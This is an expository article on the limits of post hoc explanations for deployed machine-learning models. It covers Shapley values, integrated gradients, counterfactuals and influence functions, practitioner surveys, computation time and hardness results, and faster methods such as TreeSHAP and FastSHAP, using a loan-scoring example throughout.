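# Limits of explainable AI in deployment: latency, misleading correlations and missing causal inference

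## What is an explanation of a deployed model, and who uses it?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model produced a given output. A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples, and with most modern models nobody can tell from the arithmetic why an input led to a particular output. Organisations deploy such models to price insurance, moderate forums, detect fraud and decide who may borrow money. The people affected are sometimes legally entitled to an account of the result. For example, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

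Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. It trains the model on records of past borrowers, which show who repaid. The model takes an applicant's features (inputs such as income, outstanding debt or the number of missed payments) and produces a score from 0 to 100, the estimated chance of repayment in per cent. The bank lends to applicants who score 60 or above. One applicant scores 45, the bank turns her down, and she asks why.

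If the bank's model were a short checklist with points for each feature, a clerk could answer her by showing her the points. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer such interpretable models wherever they are feasible, but add that many modern models have no known interpretable version. That leaves the bank with a post hoc explanation, which is computed after the model has been trained. There are several kinds, and they are easy to mistake for one another, so it helps to ask what each takes as input and what it produces.

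### Attributions

An attribution is a score for how much a feature contributed to one prediction. An attribution method takes the model, the applicant's features and usually a reference for comparison, such as the average applicant, and returns one signed score per feature. For the refused applicant, the scores might be −15 points for income and −10 for debt.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many randomly altered copies of the application, runs the model on each one, and fits a much simpler model to the results, with the copies nearest to the real application counting most. The weights in the simple model are the attribution. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that small changes in the random sampling can produce different explanations for the same patient. LIME's weights also don't have to add up to the difference between this prediction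 and the reference, which makes it hard to check whether anything is missing.

If the model's output varies smoothly, an engineer can take its gradient instead: the rate at which the score changes when one feature moves by a tiny amount and the others stay put. A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of one application. Income may have cost the applicant many points and still have a gradient near zero, because the score has levelled off by the time it reaches her income. Integrated gradients deal with this by moving in a straight line from the reference x′ to the actual application x and adding up the gradients on the way. For feature i of a model f:

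IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the application. The scores for all features sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in output to be explained.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide the joint winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a prediction, the features are the players and the change in the score is the winnings. All the features start hidden and are revealed one at a time, and each feature's contribution is how far the score moves when it is revealed. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features can be revealed.

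Suppose the score is 70 when the model has neither the applicant's income nor her debt, 60 with only her income, 65 with only her debt, and 45 with both. If income is added first, it moves the score from 70 to 60, a contribution of −10. If it is added second, it moves the score from 65 to 45, a contribution of −20. Income's Shapley value is the average of the two, −15. Debt contributes −5 when added first and −15 when added second, so its Shapley value is −10. The two values add up to −25, the full change from 70 to 45.

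For any number of features d, write N for the set of all features and v(S) for the score when only the features in the set S are visible. Then:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S ⊆ N that leaves out i

The right-hand bracket is what feature i adds to the features already in S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering of the features. With two features, S is either empty or contains the other feature, and each case gets a weight of one half. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes anything gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the scores. SHAP is a family of methods and software that compute or estimate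 Shapley values for model predictions.

The formula doesn't specify what value to give a hidden feature. The model needs a number for every feature, so to get the 60 in the example, with income visible and debt hidden, the software has to fill in a figure for debt. It could use one fixed reference value. For a conditional Shapley value, it draws the hidden features from cases that share the revealed values, here past applicants with the same income. For an interventional Shapley value, it draws them without regard to the revealed values, here from all past applicants, whatever their income. The intervention is on the model's inputs, not on the world. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that conditional and interventional values agree in general only when the features are independent, which income and debt are not.

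The choice of reference matters just as much. Sarpong and Commey use a tiny model, f = x₁ × x₂, which can stand for a lender that gives one point to applicants who have both a steady job and a clean payment record. For an applicant who has both, integrated gradients give each feature half a point when the reference is someone who has neither. When the reference is someone who has only the job, the job gets 0 and the record gets 1. Both calculations are correct, and the model and the applicant are the same. Such disagreement is common on real models. In a study cited by Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues ran six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both methods rank the features in the same order.

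### Heatmaps, counterfactuals and influence functions

A heatmap is an attribution for an image. The features are pixels or patches of pixels. Because a list of thousands of scores would be unreadable, the software overlays the scores on the image as colours.

A counterfactual explanation has a different form altogether. It is a small change to the input that would change the model's decision: had the applicant's income been $5,000 higher, the bank would have granted the loan. The method takes in the model, the application x and a measure of distance, and searches for the nearest altered application c that the model classifies differently:

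minimise distance(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x), where f now stands for the decision rather than the score

The result of a counterfactual search depends heavily on which inputs count as near the original and which features may change. An unrestricted search may well return a change the applicant can't make, such as a lower age. The term "counterfactual" can also mislead, because in the study of causation it means a claim about how events would have gone, whereas this search only finds inputs that the model accepts.

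Influence functions explain a prediction in terms of the training data. Given a model, its training records and one prediction, they estimate how much the error on that prediction would change if training had given each past borrower slightly more weight. Their advantage is that they don't require retraining the model for each borrower. For the refused applicant, the output would be a handful of earlier customers whose records most affected her score.

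### Who used explanations in 2020

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, which was, to their knowledge, the first study of how organisations that deploy models use explanations.

They worked with two groups. The first was around twenty data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, where one of the authors worked, held hour-long conversations with them about what their teams used models for, how they built them, what gave them trouble and whether explanations would help. The data scientists mostly wanted help with their own work, such as finding out why a model did badly on certain inputs, which features they could drop, and whether the data had drifted since launch. Those in finance also had to pass internal audits. Some also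 mentioned the public, since one company needed to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions and another had complaints to answer.

The second group, on which the paper mainly rests, was roughly thirty people at about twenty organisations. Most of these belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body that draws up good practice for the field. Bhatt and colleagues asked whether the organisation used explanations, of what type, for which audience and in what context, and how it decided when to use them. They then listed eight deployed uses:

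| Field | Purpose of the model | Explanation | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Loan repayment | Attribution | Loan officers |
| Insurance | Risk assessment | Attribution | Risk analysts |
| Content moderation | Malicious reviews | Attribution | Content moderators |
| Finance | Cash distribution | Attribution | Engineers |
| Facial recognition | Smile detection | Attribution | Engineers |
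| Content moderation | Sentiment analysis | Attribution | Quality-assurance engineers |
| Healthcare | Access to Medicare | Counterfactual explanation | Engineers |
| Content moderation | Object detection | Smallest change that fools the model | Quality-assurance engineers |

Engineers are the users in five rows and specialist staff in three. No row lists a borrower, patient or forum member as the user. Bhatt and colleagues selected the rows, so the proportions mean little by themselves, but they reported the same pattern for the whole group: engineers and data scientists were overwhelmingly the ones who used explanations, mostly to check a model before launch. Attributions were by far the most common technique, and Shapley values the most common kind of attribution. More than half of the organisations favoured influence functions for tracing a prediction back to training data, yet only one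 had deployed them. Nobody reported deploying an explanation of a model as a whole, as opposed to one of its predictions.

One firm in the study worked with lenders. Its risk analysts reviewed the Shapley values before launch to check whether the model used the features a person would use for the same task. Loan officers and other decision-makers had access to the values afterwards. Applicants did not yet see them, though the firm hoped to show them eventually. In the healthcare case, the table lists engineers as the users, even though the organisation wanted to help people correct mistakes in their Medicare applications.

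The paper uses the term "end user" loosely. It defines an end user as anyone who consumes a model's output or makes a decision based on it, which would include loan officers, but elsewhere it classes them as domain experts. The finding is strongest for the people affected by a decision, who rarely saw any explanation.

Some of the reasons had little to do with algorithms. Organisations considered an explanation correct if it matched their own experts' judgement. Computed explanations often did not, so a person had to check them first. Three organisations raised privacy concerns because an explanation can leak information about the model or its training data. Many organisations had not settled what explanations were for.

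Three further reasons were technical. Some explanations took too long to compute, as an insurer found with influence functions. Explanations could also reflect spurious correlations, as a company with a smile detector knew from its own models. And they did not identify causes, which many organisations said they wanted and one chief scientist called "the holy grail of explainability".

These findings describe practice in 2020 and come from a fairly narrow sample. The interviewees were largely members of one association, about a third of the second group were executives, and a few were professors who spoke about their consulting work. The paper is good evidence that these obstacles existed and that practitioners named them without a test to prompt them, but it gives very few counts, so it is a poor guide to how common each one was.

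### What has changed since

Explanation methods have since become common in at least one industry. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. Three quarters of the firms already used AI, and 81% of those used some explanation method. The two most popular were feature importance, at 72%, and SHAP, at 64%, and over half of the firms used three or more methods. The Bank defines feature importance as a general ranking of a model's inputs, so the SHAP figure better indicates how many firms explain individual predictions.

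The loan model is also of a type still in use. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, accounted for 32% of the uses that firms reported, compared with 10% for transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. But the survey counted firms that use an explanation method such as SHAP, so it does not show how many customers received an explanation. Firms that use SHAP may also be unsure of their own systems. Of the firms using or planning to use AI, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the technology, largely because they had bought it from outside suppliers.

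The work has also become better organised. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners that appeared between 2019 and August 2025. In studies from before 2022, individual team members typically improvised their explanations without guidance or support. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly found formal requirements, internal audits and staff in healthcare and finance whose job includes designing explanations with domain experts. This evidence comes mostly from what practitioners told interviewers, since 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues also note repeated findings that practitioners misread or distrust the explanations they produce.

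Less has changed for people outside the organisation. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Data scientists might use LIME and Shapley values for technical and legal audiences, but they had no standard method for end users. Ten of the 14 named communication with non-technical people as a difficulty. Three mentioned limited resources, including the computing load of explaining large real-time systems, so the complaint about speed had not disappeared, though three people are too few to show a trend.

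A newer survey suggests that users have somewhat wider ambitions. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 users of post hoc methods about a recent project. Attributions were still the most common, with 24 users spread over 16 techniques. Nine respondents had used counterfactual explanations, and three had used data attribution, which includes influence functions. The intended audience included machine-learning researchers and practitioners for 21 respondents, experts in other fields for 17, and non-experts for 10. Fifteen had trouble explaining results to end users, and 15 did not know how to check whether an explanation was good. Eight had either assumed or not checked that their explanations were faithful, meaning that they described what the model computes.

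Only six of the 34 respondents worked in industry, so the survey covers research projects more than deployed products, and the intended audiences may not have received any explanations. 26 respondents said the method had helped moderately or significantly, but Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that satisfied users were more likely to answer. They also point to earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

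### Three separate questions

Suppose the bank decides to send the refused applicant her attribution after all. If she is to see it together with the decision, latency matters, meaning the time between her request and the finished explanation. The model scored her application almost instantly, but the explanation takes much longer. The bank needs to know why, and whether it can produce the explanation faster without making it worse.

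Faster computing would not fix a model that relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts repayment in the bank's records but has no meaningful connection to what leads borrowers to repay. A faithful attribution would accurately describe this bad model, but the applicant, and even the bank's own engineers, might not be able to tell that the model is bad.

A loan applicant may not learn what she wants to know even when the model is free of misleading correlations and the attribution is faithful and delivered instantly. Suppose she reads that her income lowered her score by 15 points. That number describes how the model arrived at her score, but it doesn't show how earning more would affect her chance of repaying.

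## Why does an explanation take longer than the prediction it explains?

The bank runs its model once to score an applicant. Most explanation methods have to run it many more times, because they work out each feature's contribution by changing the input and recording how the score changes. A convenient unit of computation is therefore one model evaluation, which turns one complete set of features into one score.

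Suppose the bank's model has 30 features and one evaluation takes 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The bank wants to show the explanation on the same web page as the decision, and its engineers allow 50 milliseconds for it, which is enough time for 5,000 evaluations.

### Shapley values

The Shapley formula needs the score for every set of visible features. With only income and debt, there were four such sets. Each additional feature doubles the number, because it can be visible or hidden in every existing set. Researchers call these sets coalitions, after the groups of players in Shapley's games. There are 2ᵈ coalitions for d features, or 1,073,741,824 for 30 features.

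One coalition usually takes more than one evaluation. For an interventional Shapley value, the software takes a sample of past applicants, known as background rows, overwrites part of each row with the refused applicant's visible features, runs the model on all of them and averages the scores. Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025), in *ShaTS*, give the calculation for K background rows. In slightly simpler notation:

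v(S) ≈ (1/K) × Σ f(x_S, bₖ), summed over the rows k = 1 to K

Here x_S stands for the applicant's visible features and bₖ for the remaining features, whose values come from row k. With 100 rows, exact Shapley values for one applicant need about 107 billion evaluations. At 10 microseconds each, these evaluations would take more than twelve days.

KernelSHAP, a general-purpose method in the SHAP software, evaluates only a sample of the coalitions. It then fits a linear model that predicts a coalition's score from which features are visible, and the model's coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. The fit gives most weight to coalitions in which nearly all features are visible or nearly all are hidden, because a single feature's effect is clearest in these. If KernelSHAP evaluated every coalition, the coefficients would equal the exact Shapley values.

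According to its documentation, SHAP samples 2,048 coalitions plus twice the number of features by default. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* and RAPIDS, NVIDIA's software for graphics processors, use the same default. For 30 features, this means 2,108 coalitions, or roughly one in 500,000 of those possible. With 100 background rows, the bank needs 210,800 evaluations, which take 2.1 seconds, or 42 times the time budget.

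A hundred rows is a modest number. The R package *kernelshap* uses 200 by default. The example in InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations* has 455, enough for SHAP to print a warning about slow run times and suggest condensing the rows. If the bank kept its 100 rows and cut the number of coalitions to fit the calculation into 50 milliseconds, it would have to estimate 30 scores from 50 coalitions. The estimates would be very rough, and halving the sampling error generally takes four times as many samples. This is one reason some developers train an amortised explainer, a second model that outputs explanations in one pass.

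Models with few features don't have this problem. Eleven features have only 2,048 coalitions, fewer than the default sample, so the software can evaluate them all instead of sampling. The R package does so automatically for up to eight features.

The figure of 2.1 seconds also applies only if the evaluations run one after another. Real software runs them in batches, which is much faster. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) reports that a gradient-boosted model took 0.27 milliseconds to predict one case but only 4.1 milliseconds to predict 5,000, or less than a microsecond each. At that rate, the bank's 210,800 evaluations would take about 0.17 seconds, which is still more than three times the budget. Large batches also take up a lot of memory.

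### Gradients and searches

Integrated gradients require far less computation. One backward pass through a neural network, which traces the output back to the inputs, yields the gradient for all features at once, so the number of passes does not grow with the number of features. *XAI-on-RAN* (Basaran and Dressler, 2025) gives the total as k forward and k backward passes, where k is the number of points at which the software takes the gradient. If the bank used 50 points and a backward pass took about as long as a forward one, an explanation would take as long as 100 evaluations, or one millisecond.

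Integrated gradients requires a model with a useful gradient. The output of a decision tree stays flat as a feature changes and then jumps when the feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient boosting, despite its name, is built from such trees, so a bank that uses it would have to switch to another type of model to use integrated gradients.

A counterfactual search has no fixed running time. One common approach is a genetic algorithm, which starts with a collection of altered applications, runs the model on each, keeps those that come closest to changing the decision with a small alteration, and recombines them for the next round. With 100 candidates and 100 rounds, it would need 10,000 evaluations, or a tenth of a second. The healthcare organisation that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed started from a published genetic algorithm and had to build a faster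 version. If engineers stop a search early, the best candidate so far may require a larger change from the applicant than necessary. Even a completed genetic search may not find the smallest change.

Knowing the gradient helps here too. One company in the same study moderated forum posts and wanted the smallest edit that would change how its model classified a post. It used the gradient to rank the words and altered the highest-ranked first, which takes much less computation than trying every combination of words. Bhatt and colleagues found that many other tools used crude approximations or returned the nearest training record with the opposite outcome.

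### Influence functions and the insurer

Influence functions take a long time to compute because of the mathematics of training. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the total error on the training records is as low as possible. The error is like a bowl, with the trained model as a ball at the bottom. Giving one past borrower slightly more weight tilts the bowl, and the ball rolls to a new resting place. It may roll much farther in a shallow bowl than in a steep one.

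The Hessian, H, is the table of these curvatures. For every pair of parameters, it records how the slope in one direction changes as the other parameter moves. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a tilt into a movement of the ball. The influence of a training record z on the error for an applicant x is then:

I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the error, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the parameters. From right to left, ∇L(z) is the tilt that record z causes, −H⁻¹ turns the tilt into a change in the parameters, and ∇L(x) turns that change into a change in the applicant's error.

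A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, and the standard way to invert it takes on the order of p³ operations. For a neural network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries and would fill about four terabytes. Engineers can approximate the result without storing the whole matrix, but they still need ∇L(z) for every training record they want to rank. The error surface of a neural network may also be flat or curve downwards in some directions, and then the inverse may not exist or may be a poor guide to how the parameters would change if the training data changed. Bhatt and colleagues give this as one reason why influential records are hard to find quickly.

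An insurer in Bhatt and colleagues' study priced car insurance with a risk model and wanted to help customers whose premiums might rise because of their driving history. It planned to use influence functions to show each driver how it had priced similar drivers, but computing the Hessian took too long for the insurer to offer this to customers. They do not report how long the computation took.

When the insurer let the calculation finish, the results were a bigger problem than the delay. Many of the influential drivers were outliers, and the same outliers appeared for every customer. This is probably because the factor ∇L(z) in the formula doesn't depend on the customer and tends to be large for records that the model fits badly. A driver with a very unusual history therefore has a strong influence on almost every prediction. Such a list might help an engineer clean the data, but it would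 puzzle a customer who expected to see drivers like himself.

### Why there is no general shortcut

For some models, an algorithm can find exact Shapley values without going through all the coalitions. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) establishes when this is possible for independent features, by proving that computing Shapley values is then as hard as computing the model's expected value. The expected value is the model's average output over all possible applicants, weighted by each applicant's probability. A fast algorithm for either task can be turned into a fast algorithm for the other, where "fast" means that the running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square, instead of doubling with every feature.

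One half of the proof is short. An applicant's Shapley values add up to her score minus the average score, so subtracting their sum from her score gives the average.

The other half is cleverer. In the Shapley formula, a coalition's weight depends only on its size. To explain one feature, it is therefore enough to know vₖ, the total value of all coalitions of size k among the n other features, once for each value the feature itself can take. Van den Broeck and colleagues find these totals by shifting the probabilities. If each of the other features has probability p of matching the applicant's, they raise it to (p + z)/(1 + z) for some positive number z, and compute the expected value E_z under the new probabilities. For features with two possible values, they show that:

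v₀ + v₁z + v₂z² + … + vₙzⁿ = (1 + z)ⁿ × E_z

Each choice of z gives one equation, and n + 1 choices are enough to solve for all the totals. In a model with 30 such features, n is 29, so the calculation needs 30 expected values for each of the two values of the feature under study. That is 60 expected values in total, instead of a billion coalitions.

How long an explanation takes depends on whether the model's expected value is easy to compute. It is easy for a decision tree, because every path ends in a fixed output. The probability of taking a path is the product of the probabilities along it, and the average is the sum of the outputs times their probabilities. For linear regression, putting in the average of each feature gives the average output. Logistic regression also adds up weighted features, but it then converts the sum into a probability with an S-shaped curve, so putting in the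 averages no longer gives the average output. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing the expected value is then #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logical puzzle. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm for this exists. The result is surprising because logistic regression is one of the simplest models in use.

A lender can avoid the difficulty by explaining the weighted sum before it goes through the curve. The explanation is then easy to compute, but it is in log-odds, which mean less to an applicant than percentage points.

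Income and debt are not independent, so the bank also needs to know what happens when features depend on one another. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, sorted the combinations of model, data and type of Shapley value. They described dependence by hidden Markov models, in which unobserved states generate the features one after another. This family is broad enough to represent any finite set of records. Some of their results, with "hard" meaning that a fast exact algorithm is thought not to exist:

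| Model | Independent features | Dependent features, interventional values | Dependent features, conditional values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Many trees, outputs added up | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Many trees, voting on a class | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network with S-shaped units | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The second and third rows differ because when models' outputs are added together, their Shapley values add up too. If a model sums the outputs of a hundred trees, the software can compute the values for each tree separately and add them, which it can't do if the trees decide by majority vote. So the bank can get exact interventional values for the total its boosted trees produce, but it has no guarantee of exact values for the decision to approve or refuse.

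The last column shows how hard it is to compute conditional Shapley values, which respect the relationships between features. They are hard to compute even for a single tree, and even when the data distribution is just the bank's file of past applicants. Marzouk and colleagues note that popular software usually computes interventional values, including KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, an algorithm that exploits the structure of trees. The choice between conditional and interventional values thus affects both how long an explanation takes and what it means.

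These theorems cover exact answers for the worst models in a class as the models grow. They don't prove that any particular model with 30 features is hard to explain, and they don't rule out fast estimates. But Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* that even estimates can be hard for lists of simple rules, such as "flag the payment if it is large and foreign, or if the account is new and the amount is round". Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a chosen percentage of the true Shapley value for every such list, or always tell which of two features has the larger value.

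Sampling can still keep the error below, say, one point on a scale of 100. But when a value is close to zero or two values are nearly tied, even a small absolute error can change the sign or the order. A bank that sends applicants the two most important reasons for its decision could get the second one wrong.

### Measured delays

Tolay timed TreeSHAP on three models that detect attacks on networks of internet-connected devices. Each model used 39 features of network traffic to label it normal or malicious. The models were a single decision tree, a random forest that combines the predictions of 150 trees, and a gradient-boosted model of 300 shallower trees built with XGBoost.

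| Model | Predict one case | Explain one case | Ratio | Explain 5,000 cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 0.05 ms | 1.3 ms | 25 | 5.6 s | 13,026 |
| XGBoost | 0.27 ms | 3.3 ms | 12 | 1.5 s | 358 |
| Random forest | 14.1 ms | 126 ms | 9 | 701 s | 28,217 |

For one case, the random forest has the lowest ratio of explanation time to prediction time, and the single tree has the highest. Yet the forest takes the longest to explain and the tree the least time. The forest's ratio is low only because its predictions are slow, while the tree's is high because it predicts almost instantly. If the limit is 50 milliseconds, the single tree and XGBoost meet it easily, but the forest doesn't.

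The ratio of explanation time to prediction time also depends on batch size. For the single tree, it rises from 25 for one case to 13,026 for 5,000 cases. The time to explain each case hardly changes, but the tree takes only nine times as long to predict 5,000 cases as to predict one. The higher ratio is correct, but it is almost useless to an engineer trying to work out whether users have to wait.

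In a large batch, the forest takes about 140 milliseconds to explain a case, compared with 1.1 for the single tree. That is roughly what one would expect, since the forest has 150 trees with the same depth limit. The three models detected attacks about equally well, but the forest raised false alarms on 0.2% of normal traffic, against 0.5% for XGBoost and 1% for the single tree. An operator could reasonably prefer the forest for its fewer false alarms, even though each explanation takes almost forty times as long as with XGBoost. Tolay ran everything on one computer and timed the explanations of 5,000 cases only once, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact figures.

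Franco de la Peña and colleagues had a stricter deadline. They worked with data from a small but fully functional water treatment plant. Their neural network checked the latest ten seconds of sensor readings, 690 numbers in total, for signs of an attack. Because the sensors report once a second, the researchers counted any explanation that took longer than a second as too slow for live use.

Franco de la Peña and colleagues varied the number of coalitions from 500 to 8,000 and the number of background rows from 10 to 320. KernelSHAP missed the deadline in many of these settings. The larger settings often overflowed the graphics card's 16 gigabytes of memory, which forced the calculation into the computer's slower main memory. The largest, with over 2.5 million model evaluations per explanation, did not fit in main memory either. When the researchers grouped the readings by sensor before computing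 Shapley values, the calculation took less than a second in most settings.

In a further test, they kept the number of model evaluations fixed, with 2,000 coalitions and 40 background rows, and lengthened the data from 2 seconds to 60. KernelSHAP soon took more than one second again, because each evaluation had more data to process and the linear fit had more Shapley values to estimate.

Basaran and Dressler studied a mobile phone network in which software adjusts the radio equipment every 10 to 100 milliseconds. Their model took about 5 milliseconds to make each prediction of download speed. An explanation that combined integrated gradients at five points with the model's attention weights, which indicate the past moments it draws on most, added 2.8 milliseconds. Based on a separate test outside the live system, SHAP with 16 samples would have added about 15 milliseconds. That is about as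 long as three predictions, presumably because the graphics processor ran the samples in parallel. But the estimates from 16 samples varied from run to run, and taking enough samples to stabilize them was too slow.

### When does the delay matter?

The figures from the water plant and the phone network are averages, which can hide long waits. Suppose 99 explanations take 10 milliseconds each and the hundredth takes a full second. The average is just under 20 milliseconds, well within the bank's budget, but one customer in a hundred still waits twenty times as long as the budget. Anyone running a service with a deadline therefore has to check its slowest requests.

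How much the times vary depends partly on the method. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients do a fixed amount of work for a given model and settings, so long delays mostly come from the machine: other jobs in the queue, or a batch that no longer fits in memory. The length of a counterfactual search depends on the applicant. Someone just below the threshold may need only a small change, which the search finds quickly, while someone far below it may need many more rounds. (The "worst case" in the hardness theorems is something else. It refers to the hardest model in a class, not to the slowest request on one model.)

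Many explanations can arrive after the model's decision, but a content moderator who has to rule on a flagged post needs the reasons immediately. A fraud system must block a payment within moments, but the analyst who reviews the case may not open it for an hour. A lender could send a refused borrower an explanation by letter within the period the law allows. An engineer can also wait two seconds per explanation when checking a model before launch, which was the main use of explanations in 2020.

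Even the deadlines in the two live systems are less strict than they seem. Nobody can read an explanation in the 8 milliseconds that Basaran and Dressler's system takes to predict and explain. Their software sends explanations to an operator's dashboard or stores them for later analysis, so the radio equipment could act on the prediction without waiting for the explanation. Basaran and Dressler consider SHAP suitable for later audits for the same reason. At the water plant, the one-second limit is mainly there so that explanations keep up with the readings. If every reading triggers an explanation that takes two seconds, the backlog grows for as long as the plant runs.

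Delaying the explanations avoids the wait but still requires the same computation. At 2.1 seconds each, a million loan applications would take one processor 24 days to explain. Tolay projected that explaining the roughly 3.1 million cases in the full test set would take about 120 hours for the random forest and 15 minutes for XGBoost.

Explaining fewer cases reduces the total work. When half of the traffic was malicious, explaining only the alerts cut the work by about 51%, but it left out every attack that the model had missed. Tolay then added cases labelled normal whose estimated probability of attack was above a low threshold. This covered about 95% of the missed attacks and still cut the work by 15% to 23%, depending on the model. In the original test data, where almost 95% of cases were attacks, the reduction fell to between 1.7% and 2.6%. A lender that refuses one applicant in ten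 and explains only refusals would cut the work by nine tenths, but each explanation would take as long to compute as before.

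## How can explanations be made faster, and what is lost?

If the bank's model adds up the outputs of decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values without going through a billion coalitions. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes how the algorithm handles hidden features. It follows the applicant's branch when a split uses a visible feature, but when a split uses a hidden feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that went that way. The tree already stores these shares, so the software needs no background rows.

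Suppose the whole model is one tree that splits first on income and then on debt. One past borrower in five had a low income, and half of each income group had high debt. The refused applicant has a low income and high debt. The table shows how much weight each leaf of the tree gets, depending on which of her features are visible:

| Leaf | Score | Neither visible | Income visible | Debt visible | Both visible |
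|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 45 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Low income, low debt | 75 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| High income, high debt | 70 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| High income, low debt | 75 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 70 | 60 | 65 | 45 |

The totals are the four scores that gave income a Shapley value of −15 and debt −10.

Each weight is a product with one factor for each split on the way to the leaf, so a feature that doesn't appear on that path doesn't affect the weight. In a tree six splits deep, at most six of the bank's 30 features affect any one leaf's weight, which leaves at most 64 coalitions to consider. TreeSHAP doesn't need to list even these, because a coalition's weight in the Shapley formula depends only on its size. The algorithm keeps one total per size and updates these totals at every split on the way down the tree. At the leaf, it removes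 one feature at a time from the totals to find that feature's contribution.

With the shortcut, the number of steps grows as T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L is the number of leaves per tree and D is the depth. Without it, the number grows as T × L × 2ᵈ, where d is the number of features. For 300 trees with 64 leaves each, that is roughly 700,000 steps instead of 20 trillion. Lundberg and colleagues could explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

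*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) makes the calculation faster still. Suppose every other feature is visible with probability p. Income moves the applicant's score by −10 if debt is hidden and by −20 if it is visible, so its expected effect is −10 − 10p. This averages −15 over all values of p from 0 to 1, which is again the Shapley value. For a tree, the expected effect is always a polynomial in p, and a standard numerical rule can average a polynomial from its values at a few points. Eight points give the exact answer if no path has more than 16 different features, and on deeper trees the remaining error was too small to matter. On 12 test models, the method ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the older algorithm on an ordinary processor. Wettenstein and colleagues have merged it into XGBoost.

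### Fewer samples, or better ones

A neural network has no such shortcut, so the bank would have to sample coalitions. Zhang, Tian and colleagues note in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) that the variance of an estimate is inversely proportional to the number of independent samples, so halving the error takes four times as many coalitions. If the bank cut KernelSHAP's default of 2,108 coalitions to the 50 it has time for, the errors would grow about 6.5 times. An error of half a point would grow to more than three points, enough to swap the order of two reasons that are two points apart.

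Choosing the coalitions more cleverly makes explanations faster without losing accuracy. In paired sampling, the software follows each coalition with its opposite, in which the visible features are hidden and the hidden ones visible, so that some of the errors cancel. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) measured the benefit on census records, company bankruptcies and online news articles. To reach a set accuracy, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations without pairing and 250 to 1,000 with it. A different method, which samples orders of features and pairs each order with its reverse, needed 200 to 500.

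### Training a second model to explain the first

The accuracy that Jethani and colleagues used as their target was that of FastSHAP, their amortised explainer, which is a neural network. The obvious way to train such a network would be to show it thousands of applicants together with their true Shapley values, but computing those values is the very work the bank wants to avoid. FastSHAP gets around this by using the problem that KernelSHAP solves for each applicant:

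minimise E_S [ ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ )² ], where the sum runs over the features i in S,

subject to φ₁ + … + φ_d = v(N) − v(∅)

The symbols v, S and N mean the same as in the Shapley formula, and ∅ is the empty set. E_S is an average over coalitions that weights each one in proportion to (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ], where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The bracket compares the actual change in the score with the change the attributions imply. The constraint makes the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average.

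In an example with only two features, income and debt, showing the model income alone moves the score by −10 and showing it debt alone moves the score by −5, but the two attributions must add up to −25. Attributions of −10 and −5 would match the individual movements exactly but add up to only −15. Splitting the remaining −10 equally between the two features gives the smallest squared error, and the resulting attributions of −15 and −10 are the exact Shapley values.

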